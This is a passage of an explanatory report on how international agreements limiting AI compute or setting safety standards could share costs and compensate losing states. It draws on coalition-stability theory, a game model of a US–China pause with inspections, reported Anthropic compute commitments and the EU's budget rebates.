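# Sharing costs and compensating losers in international agreements on AI compute and safety

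## What would an agreement on AI compute or safety cost, and who would lose by it?

In an international agreement on AI compute or safety, states would accept common rules for developing artificial intelligence or jointly fund work that makes it safer. The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. These companies train and run their systems on compute, meaning the chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that powers them. Compute is costly and bulky, and very few firms can make the best chips, so governments can count and restrict it more easily than they can restrict ideas or software.

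Any such agreement would have costs that somebody must pay, and some members might end up worse off inside it than outside. A government that foresees this has good reason to refuse. The usual remedies are to divide the costs in a way that members accept and to compensate those who lose. The European Union has done both for decades, with many disputes, and supplies most of the evidence on how they work. No AI agreement with a compensation scheme is known to be in force, so estimates of what one would cost rest on proposals, models and comparisons.

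This section covers three kinds of agreement. A compute limit caps the compute that anyone may use for a given purpose, usually training new models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, has drafted a treaty of this kind. Common safety standards let developers build large systems but require them to test, secure and report on those systems in the same way in every member state. Under a jointly funded facility or research programme, members pay for shared data centres or for safety research whose results all of them may use. One treaty could combine all three, but they impose different costs. A compute limit is fairly cheap to administer but might be very expensive in lost business, while a joint facility needs a large budget but takes little away from anyone.

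### Four kinds of cost

Joint costs are those the members must fund together, such as a secretariat, inspections and common research. They are the easiest costs to see, because members pay them in cash and an auditor can check them. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, observed that proposals for a global AI body often neglect funding, even though some call for a total budget above $100 billion. A budget that large only makes sense if the body runs large computing facilities or pays for research on a large scale, since inspectors and a secretariat would cost a small fraction of it. A rule called the contribution key fixes each member's share of the joint costs.

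Each member also bears its own cost of compliance. A government has to staff a licensing office and receive foreign inspectors, and its developers have to run the required tests and keep records of their chips. Most of this is cash too, but ministries and companies spend it separately, and they would have spent much of it anyway. A firm that already tests its models before release loses little when a treaty requires it to. The extra cost therefore has to be estimated, and those best placed to estimate it would benefit from a high figure.

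The largest cost of a compute limit is probably the income and strategic advantage that members forgo. Measuring it requires comparing what happens under the agreement with what would have happened without it, which is very hard to guess for frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. If a negotiator had estimated the company's forgone income in mid-2025 by projecting modest growth, the estimate would have been several times too low within a year. Strategic advantage, meaning military or intelligence capabilities that a rival lacks, has no market price. It is also relative, so each rival loses less under a limit that binds both than under one that binds it alone.

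Finally, some investments already committed would lose value. The loss is what the asset would have earned minus what it can still earn in uses that the agreement permits, not the exact sum given in the contract.

This loss is easy to count twice. Suppose a company has spent 10 on a data centre and expects it to earn 12 over its life, but a compute limit would cut those earnings to 7. The company has lost 5. If it claims 5 for lost income and another 3 because a building that cost 10 is now worth 7, it has claimed for the same damage twice. Any scheme that compensates members for both forgone income and stranded investment would need a rule against this.

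### Who counts as a net loser

Whether a state loses by an agreement depends on which of two common comparisons is used. The no-agreement outcome is what the state gets if no agreement exists for anyone. Its outside payoff is what it gets by staying out while the others keep the agreement. A net loser is a state that, before any compensation, gets less inside the agreement than its outside payoff. The definition uses the outside payoff because a government deciding whether to sign can usually expect the others to go ahead without it.

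The two comparisons can give opposite answers. The figures below are invented, and each state's situation without any agreement is set at 100.

| State | No agreement for anyone | Outside, while others keep it | Inside, before compensation | Inside against no agreement | Inside against outside payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre host | 100 | 115 | 105 | +5 | −10 |
| Equipment maker | 100 | 85 | 95 | −5 | +10 |
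| Leading AI state | 100 | 100 | 97 | −3 | −3 |

If the data-centre host joins a compute limit, it gains 20 from a lower risk of AI accidents and misuse. It pays 1 towards the joint costs and 2 for compliance, gives up 9 in future business and loses 3 on data centres already built. That leaves it at 105, compared with 100 if there were no agreement. If it stays out while the others join, it still gets most of the safety benefit, say 12, because they are restraining themselves, and it gains 3 in business that members have turned away. That puts it at 115, so joining makes it a net loser by 10 compared with staying out. Compensation based on the no-agreement outcome would be zero, and so would not persuade the host to join.

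The equipment maker is in the reverse position. If it joins, it gains 10 in safety and loses 15 in sales and other costs, which takes it from 100 to 95. If it stays out, it gains 8 in safety but loses 23 in sales, because the members are its best customers and have agreed to buy only from one another. That leaves it at 85. It will therefore join without being paid, and its ministers will complain, truthfully, that the agreement has cost the country money. Their complaint can become a real threat if several such states refuse together, because their joint refusal might end the agreement and return each of them to 100.

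For the leading AI state, the payoff from staying outside an agreement is the same as the payoff from having no agreement, because little of the agreement would survive without it. The same is probably true of its closest follower. The states whose membership is most valuable therefore can't free-ride, and can only compare an agreement with open competition. Smaller states can free-ride, so the relevant benchmark for them is the payoff from staying outside while others comply.

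### The money already committed

Anthropic's listing gives the most detailed public view of how much investment an agreement might disrupt. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA, cites a confidential draft of the company's prospectus showing that it planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

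| Partner | Planned spending, $ billion | Terms reported by CNA |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely non-cancelable |
| Google | 111.1 | Payable regardless of use, to July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Payable regardless of use, to April 2036 |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft is in material breach |
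| AMD | more than 20 | AMD also buys up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock |

Later totals are higher. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, gives $895.4 billion for the period to 2045 and attributes the figure to an updated prospectus. The total was blacked out in the version Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion. These figures cover different periods, and MarketWatch's mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, so the gap between $518 billion and $895 billion doesn't measure growth. Still, they put one developer's plans at roughly $500 billion to $900 billion. Even the more expensive of the international bodies that Curl considered, at a little over $100 billion,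 would cost about a fifth of the lowest total. The joint costs are therefore likely to be the smaller part of the total cost of a compute limit.

A limit on training would certainly destroy less than the face value of this money. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers. A strict limit would idle some of the larger share, but the company says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so chips freed from training could serve them. One firm could do this at today's prices, but if every developer did it at once, the price of serving would fall and some of the value would be lost. The loss also depends on spending still to come. Tom's Hardware estimates that when all the hardware in Anthropic's five biggest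 deals of known value has arrived, the company will owe about $103 billion in an average year, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Investment on that scale depends on growth, which a limit on new and better models might well slow.

The cost of an agreement would depend on its timing. Cancelling chips that have not been made yet costs less, at least for society as a whole, than giving up chips already installed. In one recent deal, for example, the Broadcom equipment is due for delivery only from 2027.

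### Losses to firms and losses to governments

Governments sign treaties, but companies own most of the assets that a compute limit would devalue. Which company bears the loss depends on their contracts. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it committed to, so a limit that left Google's chips idle would hurt Anthropic first, and Google only if Anthropic could not pay. Under the xAI contract, however, Anthropic could leave most of the loss with xAI by giving 90 days' notice. If a new law made a contract impossible to perform, courts might also release a firm from it, which would shift the loss again.

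Guarantees spread the loss further. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, UA.News reports. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion, the difference between $29 billion and $20 billion. The financiers would bear the remaining $11 billion unless they could recover it from Anthropic. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. An international compute limit would be unusually bad for the guarantor, because it would lower the resale price of the chips while also pushing the lessee towards default. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, cited by UA.News,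 says that supplier guarantees in general can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

For an international negotiation, most of these shifts in losses between companies cancel out, because Anthropic, all six of its partners and the banks in the Broadcom deal are American. Whether Anthropic, Google or Broadcom bears a given loss matters a lot to their shareholders, some of whom live abroad, but has little effect on the total loss to the United States.

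The American government's loss is separate, and perhaps much smaller in cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which IBTimes UK attributes $72.4 billion to a change in fair value, an accounting item. Without that item it still lost about $8.4 billion, so there was probably little profit to tax. The treasury collects more from the company's employees and suppliers. A government would mainly lose strategic advantage and the tax revenue it expects later, and companies would press it to cover their own losses. Compensation from another government would help those companies only if the receiving government passed it on.

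### How the groups of states are placed

The leading AI state, at present the United States, has the most to lose under a compute limit in every category except joint costs. It would give up the most income and hold the largest stock of stranded investment. The effect on its strategic position is harder to judge because it depends on the form of the limit. A freeze at current levels would preserve its lead and save it the expense of defending that lead, whereas a fixed ceiling that rivals have not yet reached would let them catch up. Two treaties that set the same numerical limit could therefore differ greatly in how much Washington would lose. Common safety standards would burden the leader less, because its companies already do much of the required testing and their competitors would have to do it too.

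A freeze would lock a close follower, which today means China, into second place. A government that expects to overtake the leader would count that as a heavy loss, while one that expects to fall further behind would gain. Without an agreement, China also faces American export controls on advanced chips, so relaxing them would count as a benefit of joining. If an agreement left them in place, China would be accepting a limit on top of a restriction it already resents. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned against stretching the concept of national security in this field, which The Business Times' *Waico* reads as a rebuttal of American policy.

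A compute limit would reduce exports from states that make chips or chip equipment. Taiwan and South Korea manufacture advanced chips and memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build machines needed to make them. None of these places has a leading frontier developer of comparable size, so they would give up little strategic advantage. They would lose almost nothing under common safety standards, and a joint facility would give them a new customer. They also have some leverage, because verification is much easier if inspectors can count chips where they are made. Taiwan's participation would be harder to arrange, because China does not accept it as a state and would object to its signing anything as one.

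Hosts of data centres stand to lose construction work, power contracts and local taxes. Ordinary electricity customers could bear part of the loss, because if a utility strengthens its grid for data centres that never open, the upgrades still have to be paid for. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, and Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that its data centres need, as IBTimes UK reports. Where developers have paid in advance, a compute limit would not raise customers' bills, and lower demand might reduce them. Hosts outside the agreement would have the strongest reason of any group to stay out, because computing that members forbid would move to them unless members also refused to sell chips to non-members.

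States with no frontier developer are by far the largest group. A compute limit costs them little directly. They gain whatever safety it brings, but may lose something if better and cheaper models arrive later than they would have. Their main complaint is about access. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for AI Capacity-Building* (2025) warns that many countries lack the resources to build or use AI systems and risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. At the first summit of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, Iran's delegation demanded fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Such a state may want something in return for signing, but that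 doesn't make it a net loser. Money or training it receives is compensation only if the agreement would otherwise leave it worse off than staying out.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Four initiatives are under way, and none of them sets a compute limit.

The most formal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of the 29 was a G7 country or an EU member, as The Business Times noted. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had ratified first, according to a foreign ministry briefing covered in Yicai's *China Takes the Lead in Ratifying the Agreement* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Russia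 Becomes a Co-Founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but this may hold only for Russia, because the Russian decree accepting the agreement has the same date.

WAICO's founding agreement includes the phrase "joint contribution for shared benefit", and the Chinese foreign ministry says the work will focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. Neither Xinhua nor Yicai mentions a budget, a formula for dividing contributions, or compensation. An organisation with a headquarters and staff will need some rule on who pays, which may be in the text of the agreement that Klerk.ru says the Russian foreign ministry has published. The most concrete benefit offered so far comes from China itself. Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China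 establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. These places are a benefit in kind rather than compensation, because WAICO takes nothing away from the countries that would receive them.

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on secure supply chains for chips and AI infrastructure. Its purpose is closer to expanding compute among friendly states than to restraining it, although a compute limit would require the cooperation of several of its members. Separately, twenty countries and the European Union have called for AI to remain under human control, but their statement of principle doesn't commit anyone to pay. Neither initiative is known to have a compensation scheme.

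The last of the four is the dialogue on AI between the United States and China, announced on 26 September, which The Business Times describes as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails on an escalating technology contest. It has no known budget or formula for sharing costs, and talks between two governments hardly need one. But it is the only one of the four that includes both countries, and if either refused to join an agreement on compute, the other members would have very little to enforce.

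## When can payments between members make an agreement hold?

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or comply with it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, called this the essential feature of treaties on shared natural resources, and it would also be true of a treaty on compute. Each government must find the agreement worth joining and worth keeping, even when it could cheat in secret. Payments between members can help with both problems, but a payment that solves one may not help with the other.

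### The participation and compliance conditions

Let V be what a state gets inside the agreement before any compensation, and let x be the net payment it receives from the other members, which is negative if it pays. Let O be its outside payoff. The participation condition is then

V + x ≥ O.

For a net loser, V is smaller than O, so it needs a payment of at least O − V. If the members raise all the money themselves, whatever one state receives has to come from the others, so the payments add up to zero.

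The compliance condition applies to a state that has already joined and could break the rules secretly, for example by training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Let q be the probability that the others discover the breach in time to respond. Let B be what the state gets if they don't, and D what it gets if they do. Without payments, the state complies if

V ≥ (1 − q)B + qD,

where the right-hand side is the average payoff from cheating. The effect of a payment depends on whether a cheat would lose it. An unconditional payment raises both sides by x and therefore cancels out. A conditional payment, which the state forfeits if the others catch it, changes the condition to

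V + x ≥ (1 − q)(B + x) + qD.

After rearranging, the payment adds only qx to the case for complying.

Suppose V is 10, B is 16, D is 6 and the chance of discovery is one half. Cheating is worth 11 on average and complying is worth 10, so the state cheats. An unconditional payment of 2 raises the value of complying to 12 and the value of cheating to 13, so the state still cheats. If the payment is conditional on compliance, a state that cheats has an even chance of losing it. Cheating is then worth 12, the same as complying, so the payment is just enough to make the state comply. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the condition would reduce the advantage of cheating by only a tenth of the payment's face value. Conditional payments therefore depend on inspections and can't replace them.

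### Why free riding keeps coalitions small

Economists who study environmental treaties have worked mostly on participation. They borrowed their main concept, coalition stability, from the study of price cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, contrast stability with profitability, which only requires every member to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. Write P(s) for a state's payoff as a member of coalition s, P(∅) for its payoff when no coalition exists, and Q(s∖i) for what state i gets if it leaves while the rest carry on. Profitability and internal stability are then

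P(s) ≥ P(∅) and P(s) ≥ Q(s∖i).

Profitability uses the no-agreement outcome as its benchmark, and internal stability uses the outside payoff.

An agreement can benefit every member and still give each one a reason to leave. In an invented example with ten identical states, when one state restrains itself, all ten gain 1, but that state also loses 2.5, so no state will do this alone. In a coalition of k states, each member gets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k. If all ten join, each gets 7.5, compared with 0 if none do. But a state that left would get 9, because the other nine would still find restraint worthwhile.

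The same temptation to leave exists in every coalition of four or more members. With three, each member gets 0.5. If one left, the other two would each be paying 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop cooperating and the state that left would get nothing. No member therefore leaves, and no outsider joins, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. The stable coalition has three members and yields a total payoff of 22.5 across all ten states, compared with 75 if all ten cooperated.

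Barrett reached a similar conclusion from a pair of more elaborate models, one of which lets countries interact indefinitely. In both, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

Payments can enlarge a coalition like this, but they also give its founders a new reason to leave. Suppose the three members pay a fourth state 1.5 to join, which leaves it exactly as well off as it would be outside. Each founder contributes 0.5 and gains 1 from the newcomer's restraint, so its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. But a founder could now get 3 by leaving if the remaining three carried on, so the larger coalition holds only if the founders have bound themselves to stay. Carraro (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that transfers financed by the members themselves can increase the number of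 signatories, in some cases to all countries, but only with some form of commitment. According to Carraro and Siniscalco, this requirement is weaker when countries differ from one another, as states with a stake in AI certainly do.

Real treaties are much larger than these models predict. Harstad points out in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members, and more than three quarters have more than five. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals includes nearly every country. One explanation is that many treaties require little of their members. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) showed in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a coalition can be large if its members cooperate only partially. WAICO, with 38 founding members and no limit on anyone's compute, fits that pattern,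 so its size is weak evidence that a strict compute limit could attract as many members.

Members could also change what an outsider gets by agreeing that the treaty lapses if anyone leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco call this coalition unanimity and give the Maastricht treaty as an example. A state that left would fall back to the no-agreement outcome, so any profitable coalition would also be stable. In the ten-state example, each member would get 7.5 by staying and zero by leaving. The threat is hard to believe, however, because after one departure the other nine would get 6.5 each by keeping the treaty and nothing by letting it lapse. Trade sanctions have the same weakness, since they hurt the countries that impose them.

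A more promising method is to tie the agreement to a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, such as shared technology. This raises the payoff to members without raising the payoff to outsiders, and no member has to carry out a threat that would hurt itself. In an AI agreement, the benefit could be access to a jointly funded computing facility.

### When compensation can work

Whether payments among members can satisfy everyone's participation condition depends on a single comparison. The members' total payoff inside the agreement must be at least the sum of their outside payoffs:

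ΣV ≥ ΣO.

If the members' total payoff under the agreement is at least the sum of what each would get outside it, they can use payments to give every state its outside payoff and divide any surplus. If the total is smaller, any division leaves at least one state with less than its outside payoff.

In the following example, state C loses 2 by joining. The last column shows one way to keep all three states in the agreement, with the surplus of 2 shared equally.

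| State | Inside, before payments | Outside | Difference | Payment received | Inside, after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | +3 | −2⅓ | 5⅔ |
| B | 5 | 4 | +1 | −⅓ | 4⅔ |
| C | 1 | 3 | −2 | +2⅔ | 3⅔ |
| Total | 14 | 12 | +2 | 0 | 14 |

If A's payoff inside the agreement were 5 instead of 8, the total would be 11 and no payments between members would make the agreement hold. A could give up nothing and B only 1, while C would still need 2.

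Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, turned this comparison into a general rule that gives each member its outside payoff plus a share of the surplus. Under this rule, every coalition that passes the test is internally stable, and the size of the shares doesn't affect which coalitions are stable. Members can therefore argue over how to divide the surplus without putting the agreement at risk, as long as each gets at least its outside payoff.

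An agreement can fail the test even when it is the best outcome for the world. In one of Eyckmans and Finus's examples, four players produce a total of 17⅔ if they all cooperate, more than under any other arrangement. But a player that left while the other three stayed would get 4⅓, 7, 3 or 4⅓, depending on which one left. These amounts add up to 18⅔, so the coalition is 1 short of what it needs to keep everyone in. The players could never all collect these amounts, because each one assumes that the other three keep cooperating, but each player can still cite its own amount when it bargains. The best that payments can achieve in this example is a coalition of three, which yields 75.5% of the maximum.

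Well-known rules for dividing the gains do worse. A rule can seem fair and still fail if it ignores what members could get by leaving. The Shapley value, which pays each member its average contribution to the group, produces no stable coalition, and the best version of the Nash bargaining solution reaches only 45.3% of the maximum.

Payments also cannot make the agreement hold in the example used earlier to define a net loser, which had a data-centre host, an equipment maker and a leading AI state. Their payoffs total 297 inside the agreement and 300 outside it. The equipment maker gains 10, which would exactly cover the host's loss of 10 but leave nothing for the leading state, which loses 3.

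Money from outside the agreement could close a gap of that size. In *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*, Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus designed transfers that draw on both internal and external funds. Using a well-known climate model, they showed that suitable transfers may be able to bring almost all countries into a self-enforcing treaty. For AI, the natural outside contributors would be states that benefit from greater safety but have little AI development of their own to restrain. These states would also have a free-rider problem, since each would prefer that another pay.

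The climate result comes from a simulation and depends on estimates of every country's payoffs, which a government hoping for compensation has reason to distort. The payoffs also change. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that the same transfer rule is no longer optimal when members can renegotiate. An AI agreement would almost certainly have to be renegotiated, because developers' revenue and spending have grown so quickly.

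### A model of a pause between two AI powers

The problem is different when an agreement depends on two states. Neither the United States nor China could free-ride on an agreement that needs both, so the greater danger is that one of them signs and then cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case with both the participation and the compliance condition. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the model to proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China stop developing more capable systems from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

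The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. During a pause, both stop research on more capable systems but continue safety research. At each public review date, each government chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Its payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
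| R: both race | 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each calculation starts with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90% if both countries pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, of which each expects half if neither gains a decisive lead. The calculation then subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for delay. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). They therefore end up racing, and R is the payoff that either would get by refusing an agreement.

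Monitoring changes the choice by making a breakout risky. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breach, in findings per month. Each country pays 27m in advance for this monitoring. Let w be the response window, the time in which the honest country can still respond effectively. Inspectors discover a breach within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the honest country restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and both countries get R.

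A country complies if the certain payoff C is at least the average payoff from a breakout:

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Solving this for the monitoring rate gives m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to break out. In the baseline it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The cost of monitoring drops out because a cheat has paid it too. That cost does matter for participation, which requires C − 27m ≥ R, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement can satisfy both conditions only if the response window is at least

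0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

On these terms, the lowest monitoring rate that deters breakouts would let inspectors discover only about 32% of any attempted breakouts in time. The other 68% would succeed, so a government that cares about preventing a breakout, rather than making it unattractive on average, would want more monitoring.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to catch up in secret. Gan assumes, following a proposal by the AI Futures Project, that the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, twice its initial lag. For the model to fit that assumption, 81% of the follower's early progress has to come from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. But the stock of compute doubles every six months even while research on new models is paused, so a secret programme that starts later has more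 chips. In the model, catching up takes 8.61 months if the follower starts a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement no longer works after that. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but the monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, and both would rather race and get 1.0.

This result assumes that the two countries would do equally well in a race. If the leader would win 55% of control, the follower's payoff from the pause falls to 2.32 and its payoff from racing falls to 0.88, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower therefore gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The window it requires rises to 8.94 months, and the last date at which cooperation is possible moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader would win 60%, that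 date is month 2.9.

### Paying the follower

Gan doesn't consider payments between the two countries. The calculations in this subsection apply the paper's formulas to a payment from the leader to the follower, when the leader would win 55% of control.

By month 12, deterring the follower requires monitoring that costs each country about 1.50. The follower then gets 0.82 from the agreement, compared with 0.88 in a race, while the leader gets 1.18, compared with 1.12. An unconditional payment of about 0.06 from the leader would cover the follower's loss and solve the participation problem. But the follower would keep the money if it cheated, so its temptation remains at 0.477. The required window falls only from 8.94 to 8.58 months, and the final date moves to about month 12.1. A larger unconditional payment wouldn't help, because the leader would then refuse. After month 12.1 or so, the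 two countries' combined gain from cooperation is smaller than their combined cost of monitoring, and the agreement fails the total-payoff test.

A conditional payment does more. Suppose the leader promises 0.3 at the end of the period, on condition that the follower has kept the pause. That is about a fifth of the leader's own gain from cooperation before monitoring costs. The follower now gets 2.62 by complying but still 3.2 from a successful breakout, so its temptation falls to ln(2.32/1.74), or 0.288. The leader's gain shrinks to 1.26, and the most it will accept is 1.26/27, or 0.0467 findings per month. The follower's required window is

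0.288 / 0.0467 = 6.16 months,

and the final date moves to about month 22. In month 18, for instance, the leader would get 1.25 after paying for monitoring and the follower, while the follower would get 1.49. Without the payment they would be racing, for 1.12 and 0.88.

If the leader promised a smaller conditional payment of 0.1 at the start of the pause, deterring the follower would take less monitoring. Each country would save about 0.15, so the leader would come out ahead even after making the payment.

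The leader must also satisfy its own compliance condition. Promising to pay 0.3 makes cooperation less attractive to it, and it could refuse to pay if it broke out. The condition therefore holds only if the response window is at least 10.74 months, compared with 5.39 without the payment. Gan's baseline fixes the window at 12 months, so the leader meets the condition at a payment of 0.3 but would fail it at 0.35.

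The fixed window is a generous assumption, because growing compute would also help a secret programme in the leader's country. In one variant in the paper, a breakout by the leader succeeds once it has made as much progress as full-speed development would make in its first 12 months, so the window shrinks over time. With a promised payment of 0.3, cooperation then fails after month 2.6, much earlier than with no payment.

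A deposit would largely solve this problem. The leader could place the 0.3 with a third party at the start and would lose it if it cheated. The leader's required window would then be 6.16 months, the same as the follower's.

| Payment from leader to follower | Window required to deter the follower (months) | Window required to deter the leader (months) | Last workable month if the leader's window stays at 12 months | Last workable month if the leader's window shrinks |
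|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 5.39 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.06, unconditional | 8.58 | 5.18 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.3, promised if the follower complies | 6.16 | 10.74 | 22.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.3, deposited in advance by the leader | 6.16 | 6.16 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| 0.3, but an undetected cheat keeps it | 8.77 | 10.74 | 11.4 | 2.6 |

The deposit's rules would have to let the follower restart its own programme and still collect the money if the leader cheated. Otherwise the follower would get 0.9 by waiting and 0.88 by restarting, so the leader would have no reason to fear a response.

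Gan does study a term that works like a conditional payment to both sides. The two countries commit to the same amount of safety research, which inspectors verify along with the pause, and the benefit lasts only while both comply. In the version with equal stakes, this term lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, and moves the final date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Unlike a transfer, joint safety research doesn't make cooperation less attractive to the leader, so it would make sense to try the research first if both options were available.

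### How far to trust the result

The gain from a conditional payment depends heavily on when the follower would lose the money. The estimate of month 22 assumes that any breach comes to light before the leader pays, even if too late for the leader to respond. That is plausible if the payment falls due at the end, because a successful breakout would be hard to hide for long. If the leader pays in advance, or the breach stays secret past the payment date, an undetected cheat keeps the 0.3. The final date is then month 11.4, barely later than with no payment. A smaller sum works better in that case because it costs the leader less. A payment of 0.06 that the follower loses only if caught in time would move the date to about month 13. But paying at the end shifts the risk to the follower, which would have to trust a rival to pay after the restraint was over, and promises of compensation aren't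 always kept.

The direction of the effects is more credible than any of the dates, because the payoffs are assumptions and the dates vary widely with the assumed risk. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control, so a payment of 0.3 has no equivalent in dollars. The AI Futures Project's scenario is far more dangerous than the game's baseline, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. In that scenario, the leader would rather wait than restart after a breach, so nothing deters the follower from breaching until safety research has made a race less deadly. As a result, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28%, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

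It is also unclear whether catching up would give the follower a decisive advantage. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final achievement mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat and the leader much less reason to pay. Even when every condition holds, racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will race if it expects the other to, and a payment that depends on cooperation doesn't remove that expectation.

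Free riding becomes a problem again with more than two countries. A third state with enough chips could develop what the other two had given up, so it would also have to restrain itself or receive compensation. If several rich members shared the cost of paying the follower, each would prefer that the others pay, as the founders did in the ten-state example. The model leaves out these problems, so it is a reasonable first approximation only while two countries are far ahead of the rest.

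The form of the payment matters too, because compensation in chips would speed up the follower's own research. Gan finds that, with the same six-month lag and equal stakes, the final date can move from month 18.9 to month 8.0 when a follower relies more on its own research and less on the leader's ideas. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring no agreement would be possible even at the start. Giving the follower chips could therefore shorten the response window by more than the payment lengthens the agreement.

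Cheaper inspections have none of these drawbacks. With equal stakes, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. When the leader would win 55% of control, the same formulas show cooperation lasting until about month 30 if monitoring costs half as much, compared with month 22 under the conditional payment of 0.3. A leader with a limited budget would probably do better to fund verification before offering its rival money.

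## How does the EU decide who pays for its budget, and what have rebates achieved?

A model can show how large a payment would have to be, but governments still have to agree on the amount and who pays it. Members of the European Union have argued over both for about fifty years. The 27 members fund a common budget, and several of those that pay in more than they get back have won rebates. A rebate is a reduction in a state's contribution that the others grant because they accept its net payment is excessive.

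### Every member can block the budget

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time in the Multiannual Financial Framework. The framework caps total spending and each broad category of spending, and annual budgets must stay within those caps. About 59% of the current framework, which covers 2021 to 2027, goes to income support for farmers and to regional, social and rural programmes, according to figures in the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), a negotiating text for the next period. These programmes pay much more to some countries than to others, which causes most of the disputes.

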